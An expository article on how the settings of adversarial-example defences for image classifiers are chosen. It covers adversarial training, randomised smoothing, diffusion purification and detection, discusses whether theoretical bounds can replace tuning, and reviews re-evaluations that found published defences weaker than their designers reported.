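# How the settings of adversarial defences are chosen, and whether theoretical bounds can replace tuning

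## What settings does a defence have, and what would a bound on them say?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err, usually by changing an ordinary input so little that a person would not notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the examples of a malicious program that a malware detector classifies as harmless and a road sign that a self-driving car misreads. A defence is a change to the model, its training or its inputs that makes such errors harder to cause. Every defence has settings, or hyperparameters, which are numbers that the designer fixes before training or deployment and that are not learned during training. Designers choose most of them by trial and error. A mathematical bound could in principle replace some of those trials with calculation.

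Small changes to an input can fool a model because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who may shift every pixel by at most ε can move the score by ε·m·n by shifting each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 9.8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with the same m, a shift of 1/255 moves the score by about 29.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument and tests it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

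The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker is assumed to make. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give the example of an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, which allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels.

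For a neural network nobody can read the worst perturbation off the weights, so attackers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input, moves every pixel a small step s in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget:

x_new = Π [ x + s · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)) ]

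Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and Π for the step that pulls the input back. After enough repetitions the loss stops rising, and the attacker keeps the result.

An attack's search can miss a perturbation that would fool the model, so robust accuracy needs to be distinguished from accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly under one particular attack, and is never lower than robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point. The same network kept 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points, so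 its robust accuracy is at most 89.3%.

### Four defences and their settings

Adversarial training runs the attack during training and teaches the model on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two players:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, is the attacker's search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. E is the average over the data, and the outer minimisation picks weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, so the designer has to choose the number and size of the steps and how long to train. Some versions add a weight that balances clean and perturbed examples. Goodfellow and colleagues set it to 0.5, their initial guess, and saw no need to try other values.

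Randomised smoothing changes how a network is used without changing the network itself. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies the copies and takes the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input, called the certified radius, which grows with σ and with the winning class's share of the vote. Since no one can compute that share exactly, the defender estimates it from samples and accepts a small probability α that the certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images.

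Purification tries to clean the input before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. They add noise to the suspect image up to a time t* between 0 and 1 to mask the perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise. If t* is too small, the perturbation survives, but if it is too large, the noise also destroys the image's content and the model generates a different picture. *NADD* (2026), a later purification method, still treats t* as a key hyperparameter and starts from the same trade-off.

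A detector rejects an input when some score exceeds a decision threshold, rather than repairing it. The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) needs nearly every kind of setting. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures how far the prediction moves, which is only a short distance for a natural image. It also runs its own attack on the input and counts the steps until the label changes, on the reasoning that natural images lie close to some decision boundary. An attacker can beat the noise check by pushing the image deep into the wrong class, but that moves it away from the boundary and raises the step count. The detector counts steps towards a chosen class and steps towards any other class separately, so it has three scores and three thresholds.

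| Defence | Setting | Published value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Number of attack steps | 40 (MNIST); 7 (CIFAR-10, small colour photographs) | Mądry and colleagues |
| | Step size | 0.01 at ε = 0.3 (MNIST); 2 at ε = 8 on a 0–255 scale (CIFAR-10) | Mądry and colleagues |
| | Training length | Until the error on perturbed validation images stops falling | Goodfellow and colleagues |
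| Randomised smoothing | Noise level σ | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 (ImageNet) | Cohen and colleagues |
| | Number of samples | 100 to pick the class, 100,000 to estimate its share | Cohen and colleagues |
| | Failure probability α | 0.001 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Purification | Diffusion time t* | 0.075 or 0.1 (CIFAR-10); 0.15 (ImageNet) | Nie and colleagues |
| Detection | Noise level σ | 0.1 (ImageNet); 0.01 (CIFAR-10) | Yu and colleagues |
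| | Step size and step limit | 0.005 and 200 towards a chosen class; 0.2 and 1,000 towards any other (ImageNet) | Yu and colleagues |
| | Decision thresholds | Three, giving false alarms on 10% or 20% of natural images | Yu and colleagues |

### Assumptions about the attacker

The table of settings omits the budget ε and the norm because they describe the attacker, so no theorem about a defence can derive them. Arguments about the task can still limit them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier need not respond to smaller changes. At the upper end, Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. These limits are far apart, and choosing a budget between them is a judgement about the application. In malware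 detection, the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker only needs the program to keep working.

Carlini and colleagues therefore treat these assumptions, which they call the threat model, as part of the defence. If a designer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a change that is small in ℓ∞ but larger than 1.5 in ℓ2 is useful to know about but does not disprove the claim.

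Some settings describe an attack but are chosen by the defender. The seven steps in adversarial training are those of a simulated attacker, and a real attacker may take 7,000. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' detector searches for a label change within a budget of 0.03, while their main tests allowed the attacker 0.1. Theory can reasonably address such settings, because the designer controls them and wants a particular result from them.

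### Convex and non-convex problems

How well theory can predict the number of steps needed depends largely on the shape of the function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The simplest example is x². Its gradient is 2x, so gradient descent with step size 1/4 replaces x with x − 2x/4 = x/2, halving the distance to the minimum at each step. Starting from x = 8, the distance is about 0.016 after nine steps and 0.008 after ten, so we can calculate in advance that getting within 0.01 of the minimum takes ten steps.

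The calculation uses the smoothness constant L, a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. For x², L is 2, so gradient descent converges with any step size below 2/L, which is 1.

The function 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² is non-convex. It has two valleys, one at x = 1 where its value is −5 and a deeper one at x = −2 where its value is −32, with a ridge between them at x = 0. Descent in small steps from x = 0.5 reaches the shallow valley and stays there, however many more steps it takes. The starting point determines which valley it reaches.

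An attacker tries to maximise the loss, which is easier when the loss is concave in the perturbation. In adversarial training of a neural network, the loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, so the problem is called non-convex–non-concave. If the inner search stops on a low peak, the model trains against a weaker perturbation than the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found many separate peaks of very similar height. This is good evidence that the search usually does well on networks like theirs, though they grant that it does not rule out an isolated higher peak. It also does not show how many steps the search would need on another network.

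### What theory might supply

At best, theory gives the exact value of a setting. For the linear model above, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is ε times the sign of each weight, with the overall direction set by the label. One attack step of size ε finds this perturbation, so a second step is unnecessary.

Theory can often give only a range for a setting. Nie and colleagues proved that as t* grows, clean and perturbed images become harder to tell apart, but their upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original also grows. So t* should be neither too small nor too large. Their theorems do not specify either end of that range, and the values in the table came from elsewhere.

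A scaling rule specifies how a setting should change when something else does. Cohen and colleagues argue that images of higher resolution tolerate more noise. This is because averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide one and cuts the σ of independent noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take four times the σ for the same damage. Someone who has found a good σ for small images can use this rule to set σ for larger ones, but the rule doesn't provide the first value.

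Theory can also help evaluate a setting after it is chosen. However the designer picks the noise level σ, the certified radius then gives the robustness guaranteed with that σ for a given input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives a similar guarantee for adversarial training, an upper limit on the trained model's loss under any shift of the data up to a stated size. Such guarantees do not pick the setting, but they let the designer compare candidates by what they provably achieve, not only by how they perform against the attacks someone thought to run.

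### When a bound is usable

A bound has to pass three tests before it can replace any tuning.

Even a correct bound may not give the designer a usable value if its constants can't be computed. Ten steps could be shown to be enough for x² because L and the starting distance were known. But many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their gradient jumps at zero, so no finite L exists, and Sinha and colleagues need smooth units for their guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that a related constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change near a given input, is intractable to compute for general networks.

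The bound must also be tight enough to exclude at least one setting that someone would consider; otherwise it is vacuous, even if true. Suppose each of a network's 20 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can increase it by at most a factor of about a million. If the scores of the top two classes differ by 1, the bound guarantees the prediction only against input changes of roughly a millionth, far smaller than 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit pixel can register. Cohen and colleagues report that bounds on a whole network's rate of change tend to be very loose for expressive networks.

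Finally, the bound must hold against an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. Experiments are a poor substitute for a proof here. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

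A proof can fail this test too if it fixes the attacker's behaviour in advance. In the purification theorem, the t* needed to bring clean and perturbed images within a given distance depends on the distribution of the perturbed images, which an attacker who knows t* can change. The smoothing certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius, so knowing σ does not help an attacker who stays within it.

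## How are the settings chosen today?

Most designers start with a value from an earlier paper. If it performs badly, or if they have computing time to spare, they run the defence with several values and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is images set aside for this purpose. They may let a program decide which values to try next.

### Inherited values

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the published settings of 21 adversarial-training methods, all applied to CIFAR-10. The batch size, the number of images the network processes between weight updates, ranged from 32 to 256. The number of passes through the training data ranged from 30 to 300. Weight decay, a small pull towards zero applied to every weight at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002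 became common because Mądry and colleagues had used it.

Copying settings from an earlier paper requires no tuning and often works when the new task resembles the old one. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) tested defences that add random noise to a network's input or weights. They began with six noise levels between 0.01 and 0.5 that an earlier paper had suggested for small networks on MNIST, but all six did poorly on VGG19, a large ImageNet classifier. They then tried 50 values between 0.01 and 10 for noise on the input alone, and 50 between 0.0001 and 0.1 for defences that also add noise to the weights.

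One of the two values they recommend for input noise is 2.46, which is about 1% of the brightness range because VGG19 takes pixels on a 0–255 scale. If the MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the equivalent noise level would be 0.0096, almost exactly the lowest of the six inherited values. The inherited values may have failed partly because the pixel scale had changed.

### Searching by hand

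*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) is a typical example of choosing settings by a small search. The defence replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the main object, and then smooths the picture with a wavelet filter. The designer has to set the number of replacements K, the size r of the neighbourhood the new pixels come from, and a smoothing coefficient σ. Prakash and colleagues ran a linear search over a small range of these settings, using 300 ImageNet images that they kept out of their final tests, and chose K = 100, r = 10 and σ = 0.04.

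In their later tests, accuracy depended much more on K, the number of replacements, than on the neighbourhood size r. Against a one-step attack, accuracy was 75.7% with 10 replacements, 79.7% with 100, 71.7% with 1,000 and 69.1% with 10,000. Accuracy suffers when K is too small or too large, as with the diffusion time t* in purification. On clean images, accuracy fell from 98.1% with 100 replacements to 80.3% with 10,000. Increasing r from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy against the one-step attack by three points.

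With 300 images, a search can detect the large effect but not small ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 2.3 percentage points. Testing every candidate on the same images makes comparisons somewhat more precise, because the candidates misclassify many of the same images.

When two settings interact, designers usually try every combination, which they call a grid search. Potdevin and colleagues did this for a defence that makes m copies of a network, disturbs each copy's weights by a relative amount λ and takes a majority vote. They tried 25 values of λ and seven of m against six attacks, or 1,050 cases. They first required the defended network to keep 99% of its accuracy on clean images. Among the combinations that did, they looked for high accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, and chose seven copies with λ = 0.05. When they lowered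 the requirement to 98%, the choice became 63 copies with λ = 0.11, which takes nine times as many network evaluations per image. The chosen setting therefore depends on how the designer scores the results as well as on the results.

### No single setting fits every model

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied two settings of adversarial training: the share of each batch replaced with perturbed images, and the perturbation budget used in training, which can differ from the attacker's ε. They combined ten shares with five budgets, trained each of the 50 combinations ten times and averaged the results. They did this for a small network on MNIST and a larger one on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which made 1,000 training runs in all.

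On the MNIST map, accuracy under attack mostly rose with both settings, then dropped sharply when the training budget reached 0.3 and every image in the batch was perturbed. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the drop to the network being too small to fit such strong perturbations. The SVHN map instead had several separate peaks and valleys. In a later search, the best MNIST combination perturbed 86% of each batch, while the best SVHN combination perturbed 48%. Both used a training budget about 1.6 times that of the attack in the final test. Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that designers must tune these settings for each model and dataset.

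They also found that the most robust combination can be a poor choice overall. On SVHN, its accuracy was 40.0% on perturbed images but only 70.9% on clean ones, compared with 99.3% on clean images after ordinary training. When they limited the acceptable loss of clean accuracy to 14 points, the search found another peak, with an accuracy of 38.3% on perturbed images and 85.6% on clean ones. This is 1.7 points lower on perturbed images than the most robust combination, but 14.7 points higher on clean ones.

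### Automated search

A program can choose the combinations to try. Duesterwald and colleagues compared an evenly spaced grid, random choice and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses earlier results to propose promising combinations. They tuned on 12,000 validation images and measured the outcome on a separate test set. Random choice did best with only a few trials, and TPE generally did best with more. The grid's results were erratic, because a slightly finer grid may skip a good point that a coarser one happened to hit. All three methods came close to their best results after about 50 trials.

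Fifty random trials can be enough partly because each has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of combinations. The chance that n trials all miss them is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 8% for n = 50. This holds for any number of settings and any shape of map, but if the map has one narrow peak, most of the best 5% may lie well below it.

### Unequal tuning distorts comparisons

Researchers usually test a new defence against older ones. If they tune the new one more carefully, some of its apparent advantage comes from the tuning. Pang and colleagues began their study after others had shown that plain adversarial training, when stopped early, matched almost all later improvements. Pang's team suspected that ordinary training settings explained some of the differences between published methods.

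Weight decay had a surprisingly large effect. Pang and colleagues trained the same network three times on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, changing only this setting. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 49.45% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 52.08% with 0.0002 and 56.60% with 0.0005, a difference of 7.15 points between the lowest and highest. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, the difference was 5.76 points. Accuracy on clean images varied by less than 0.3 points, so a designer who tuned on clean images would have had almost no reason to prefer one value.

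A gap of this size can reverse the ranking of two methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty when the network's predictions on clean and perturbed copies of an image differ. Its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while an influential version of plain adversarial training by Rice, Wong and Kolter used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values, and obtained these accuracies under AutoAttack on the same type of network:

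| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value used. With the weight decay that each group originally chose, it trails by about 1.3 points. Someone comparing the published versions could conclude that the TRADES penalty does harm, although it helps at both values when weight decay is equal.

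Other settings mattered to varying degrees. Switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by 4.7 points on a smaller network. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed the result by less than 0.3 points. Pang and colleagues recommend defaults for CIFAR-10 that include a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005, but warn that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

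These choices also affect public rankings. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its CIFAR-10 list from late 2020, the original TRADES model ranked 19th with 53.08%, and a TRADES model retrained by Pang and colleagues ranked 13th with 54.39%. The retrained model also used a network twice as wide, so the settings don't explain the whole difference. Pang and colleagues had selected its weight decay by comparing alternatives, and had compared two ways of running the network's normalisation layers while generating perturbed images, but they took its initial learning rate of 0.1 from earlier work.

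### Equal tuning in certified training

Certified training offers a cleaner test because its final score doesn't depend on an attack. It replaces the inner maximisation with an upper bound on the loss that holds for every perturbation within the budget. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the range of values that each layer can produce. For example, if a network computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs are between −1 and 1, their sum is between −2 and 2. The ReLU output is then between 0 and 2, and the network's output is also between 0 and 2. This proves that no input in the range can make the output negative.

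After training, a verifier measures certified accuracy, the share of test images it can prove safe, which never exceeds robust accuracy. IBP's bound is often far too pessimistic, so newer methods train on a less pessimistic estimate. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the IBP bound and the loss that PGD finds, and the weight is another setting to choose.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained IBP and its successors with the same code, verifier and tuning effort. It argues that papers proposing new methods had systematically under-tuned and had often copied the older methods' scores from papers that used weaker verifiers. The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP with that of the best of four newer methods. The first number in each cell comes from the earlier literature and the second from the retrained models.

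| Dataset and budget | IBP | Best newer method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | 98.39 → 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | 26.09 → 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

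After retraining, the newer methods kept most of their lead over IBP where that lead had been large. They kept 81% of it at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 96% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but less than a third at the larger budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The remaining lead on MNIST at 0.3 amounts to 15 images out of 10,000. In relative terms, Mao and colleagues report that IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than that of the best newer method in the literature, and 2.48% higher after retraining.

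Part of this improvement came from the code, because Mao and colleagues also corrected how earlier code handled normalisation layers. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the corrected code with the old settings raised certified accuracy from 93.10% to 93.18%, and new settings raised it to 93.80%. That suggests most of the gain in this case came from tuning. But the correction also made it possible to tune a setting that the old code had to leave fixed, so Mao and colleagues decline to say how much of the gain came from each. They also consulted validation results during tuning and report final scores on the validation set, as others in the field do, which may slightly inflate the scores of all the methods.

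Their search shows that some settings transfer poorly between budgets. For MTL-IBP, they tried weights between 0.01 and 0.05 on the IBP bound at small budgets, but between 0.4 and 0.6 at large ones. A small penalty on the size of the network's weights raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.45% to 55.99% at a budget of 2/255, but lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255.

### What a search costs

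Adversarial training makes every trial more computationally intensive, because each attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) found that it took up to seven times as much computation as ordinary training. They tested 19,208 configurations on three pairs of networks and datasets, with ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the datasets. The study took about 50,000 GPU hours, or nearly six years on a single GPU.

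Part of the tuning effort comes from training in two phases. Designers often train on clean images first and introduce perturbed ones later, which saves time. Both phases need a learning rate, a batch size and a momentum, which determines how much of the previous update carries over into the next. Mendes and colleagues allowed two values for each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. They also varied the attack's step size (two values), the share of training devoted to the adversarial phase (five) and the share of perturbed images in each batch (four). If both phases use the same learning rate, batch size and momentum, the grid has 8 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 320 configurations. If the adversarial phase gets its own values for these three settings, the grid has eight times as many, or 2,560.

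The larger grid takes about 5,800 additional GPU hours at the study's average of 2.6 per configuration. That average includes many shortened runs, so a search with full training runs would take more.

Separate tuning typically brought a modest benefit. Mendes and colleagues compared the best configuration in the larger grid with the best in the smaller one, across all three networks and several budgets. By geometric mean, separate tuning reduced the error on clean images by 9%, the error on perturbed images by 5%, and the average of the two errors by 6%. These are relative reductions, so a 5% cut takes an error of 40% down to 38%. The larger grid contains every configuration in the smaller one, so its best result cannot be worse on the same measurements. Some of the gain may be luck, because the best of a larger set of noisy results tends to look better.

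Mendes and colleagues also report maximum reductions of 80%, 43% and 56% for the same three measures. These come from a different comparison, in which the clean phase can use any settings in the grid, including bad ones. They show how much a separately tuned adversarial phase can recover after a poor start. When only the best configuration from each grid was compared, the largest reduction was about 30%. In the ten cases with the biggest gains, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. This makes sense, because a network already trained on clean images should need only small adjustments.

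Training with fewer attack steps takes less time and can help rank the candidates. Mendes and colleagues trained the same configurations with one attack step and with 20, and checked whether the same ones did well in both. The correlation between the errors was above 95% on ImageNet and above 90% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it was around 70% at the smaller budget and as low as 53% at the larger one, where models trained with one step can suddenly lose their robustness. With five or ten steps, the correlation stayed above 80% in every case. One-step training took 54% less time than 20-step training in the median case, and five-step training took 42% less.

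Mendes and colleagues then built this shortcut into taKG, an automated search program. taKG fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which configuration to test next and how much computation to use for the test. It could already shorten training, and the new version could also reduce the number of attack steps. On SVHN, this version found an equally good configuration 2.1 times as fast as taKG without the extra option and 3.7 times as fast as HyperBand, a popular method that starts many short runs and continues only the best. The speedups on ImageNet were smaller, at 1.28 and 1.97 times. SVHN had the largest speedups even though one-step results were least reliable there. The program doesn't have to rely on those results alone, since it can retest promising configurations with more steps.

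### Why designers rely on trial

Designers can test a setting without making assumptions about the shape of the model's function. They run the defence with each value and count the errors, so they need neither a smoothness constant nor a guarantee that the inner maximisation finds the highest loss. The same procedure works for detectors, smoothed classifiers and adversarially trained networks, even when nobody understands why one value works better than another.

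A trial also measures the accuracy the designer cares about, at least for the attacks tried. A theorem may only limit the loss or the distance between two images, and the designer must then work out what that means for accuracy. The dependence on the chosen attacks is a weakness, and a public benchmark with a fixed attack can make it worse by encouraging researchers to tune against that attack. *RobustBench*, which introduced the ranking of the same name, therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the listed models.

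Trials also show how settings interact. Pang and colleagues found that gains from separate improvements don't simply add up. Some alternatives to ReLU units did much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005 and needed a value ten times smaller. A bound for one setting usually assumes fixed values for the others, so the designer may have to recalculate it whenever those values change.

Theory can still be useful if it replaces only part of the search. In Mendes and colleagues' larger grid, a bound that fixed the share of perturbed images would cut the number of configurations from 2,560 to 640. Scaling rules can also shorten the search. One such rule, borrowed from ordinary training, is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues tested it by raising the batch size from 128 to 512. With the old learning rate, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.60%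 to 50.17%. With the learning rate multiplied by four, it was 55.49%, so the rule recovered most of the loss without a new search.

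## Does a tuned setting hold against an attacker it was not tuned for?

A search ranks candidate settings by the model's accuracy under the attack that the designer chose. This accuracy can exceed robust accuracy because the attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model. A high score therefore does not show whether a setting made the model more robust or made the attack miss more of those perturbations.

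*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) calls the gap between a model's true and measured risk its obscurity to the attack. The search still finds the best candidate if this gap is the same for all of them, but it can go wrong if the gap varies.

Uesato and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy under a stronger attack varied widely between defences. PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image towards the kind seen in training before a network classifies it. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 75% under the strongest attack its designers had tried, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network under PGD. Under a stronger attack, PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%, while that of the adversarially trained network barely changed. Uesato and colleagues had set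 the limit on how far PixelDefend may alter each pixel to 16, the value that did best in the original PixelDefend paper.

### Settings that hide the gradient

PGD stalls when a setting makes the loss gradient vanish. Suppose a network with two classes scores the correct class 2 points above the wrong one, and multiplies both scores by a constant k before turning them into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then log(1 + e^(−2k)), and its slope with respect to the score difference has size k/(1 + e^(2k)). This size is 0.12 when k = 1 and about 10⁻⁸⁵ when k = 100, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

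Multiplying both scores by k = 100 leaves PGD with no direction to move in, so accuracy under attack stays close to clean accuracy. But it never changes which score is larger, so every perturbation that fools the network with k = 1 also fools it with k = 100. A search over k based on accuracy under PGD would choose a large value and gain no robustness.

An attacker can get around this by working on the score difference directly, as Uesato and colleagues did. PixelDefend and JPEG compression need a different kind of attack. PixelDefend runs a long optimisation on each image, and the gradient shrinks as the attacker traces it back through the steps. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient. Against both defences, Uesato and colleagues shifted the input slightly at random and used the changes in the output to estimate a direction for the attack. This works without gradients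 but takes far more computation.

| Defence | Data and budget (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | About 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | Just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | About 1% |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |

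The learned denoiser had usable gradients, but its designers had tested it with perturbations made for the undefended network. It failed when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Adversarial training held up best. The gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of the images that PGD had missed.

A decision threshold can fail in the same way. Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector that rejects images to which a generative model assigns low probability. With the threshold set to reject 1% of natural images, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial images made without regard to it. When the attack also raised the images' probability, the detector caught none at the same threshold. The false-alarm rate was still 1%, since it depends only on natural images.

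### Settings that add randomness

A defence that adds noise computes a slightly different function each time it runs. If the attacker follows the gradient from a single run, the perturbation partly fits noise that won't recur. To succeed reliably, the perturbation has to raise the average loss over the noise. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the defence many times and averaging the gradients from those runs.

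The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose that the average gradient for one pixel is g, and that gradients from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10g. The mean over n runs has a standard deviation of 10g/√n, so it has the correct sign with probability Φ(√n/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% for one run, 67% for 20, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. With one run, PGD moves 46% of such pixels the wrong way, which cancels most of the step.

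If the noise in the gradient doubles, the attacker needs four times as many draws for the same reliability. If the designer raises a defence's noise level but keeps the number of draws fixed, accuracy under attack can rise even though the average loss is just as easy to increase as before. A fair comparison of noise levels therefore requires increasing the number of draws, or attack steps, until accuracy stops falling. The same applies to defences that randomise a network's weights.

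The attacker also needs to draw new random patterns during the attack. The designers of the random resizing defence tested it with an attack that averaged over 21 fixed patterns, and the defence kept 36% accuracy. A perturbation can fit those 21 patterns and fail on others. When Uesato and colleagues drew a new pattern at every step, accuracy fell to about 1%.

Attacks now routinely average over random noise draws, and *NADD* uses 20 draws in its adaptive attacks. But an attack with enough draws can still stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses an attack that averages over the noise to test diffusion purifiers on pages from a web shop. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a run of a second attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. The 15-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 pages, and its interval runs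 from 2.5 to 30 points. Scoring the finished perturbations again on 32 fresh draws changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

### What re-evaluations found

Researchers have repeatedly found that published defences did worse than their designers reported. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, and that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on hidden gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences and found that no single strategy would have worked against all of them.

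Some newer defences optimise the input or the model for each test image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a representative set of these. None was significantly more robust than a fixed defence, and some made the underlying model both less robust and slower.

Diffusion purification is hard to evaluate because it combines randomness with a long computation. Some attacks avoid computing gradients through the purifier by assuming it returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works against blurring and JPEG compression, which change images little, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images. Under such an attack, a longer diffusion time t* could make the defence look stronger partly because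 the approximation gets worse.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports three re-evaluations that used better attacks. Two of them, one using full gradients averaged over the noise, measured accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83%. The third controlled the randomness, so that the attacker faced a deterministic defence, and measured 16.8%. Most defenders would assume a less powerful attacker. The higher estimates are more relevant if nobody can predict the noise, but some 30 points of accuracy then depend on the noise staying unpredictable.

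Designers still choose purification settings with a single attack. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares values of three settings under PGD alone, although it warns that an earlier way of computing gradients tends to overstate robustness. Privacy research has a similar problem. Researchers had judged defences against the reconstruction of training data using fixed attacks with fixed settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-tests these defences with simple adaptations of the attacks, which recover substantially more of the data.

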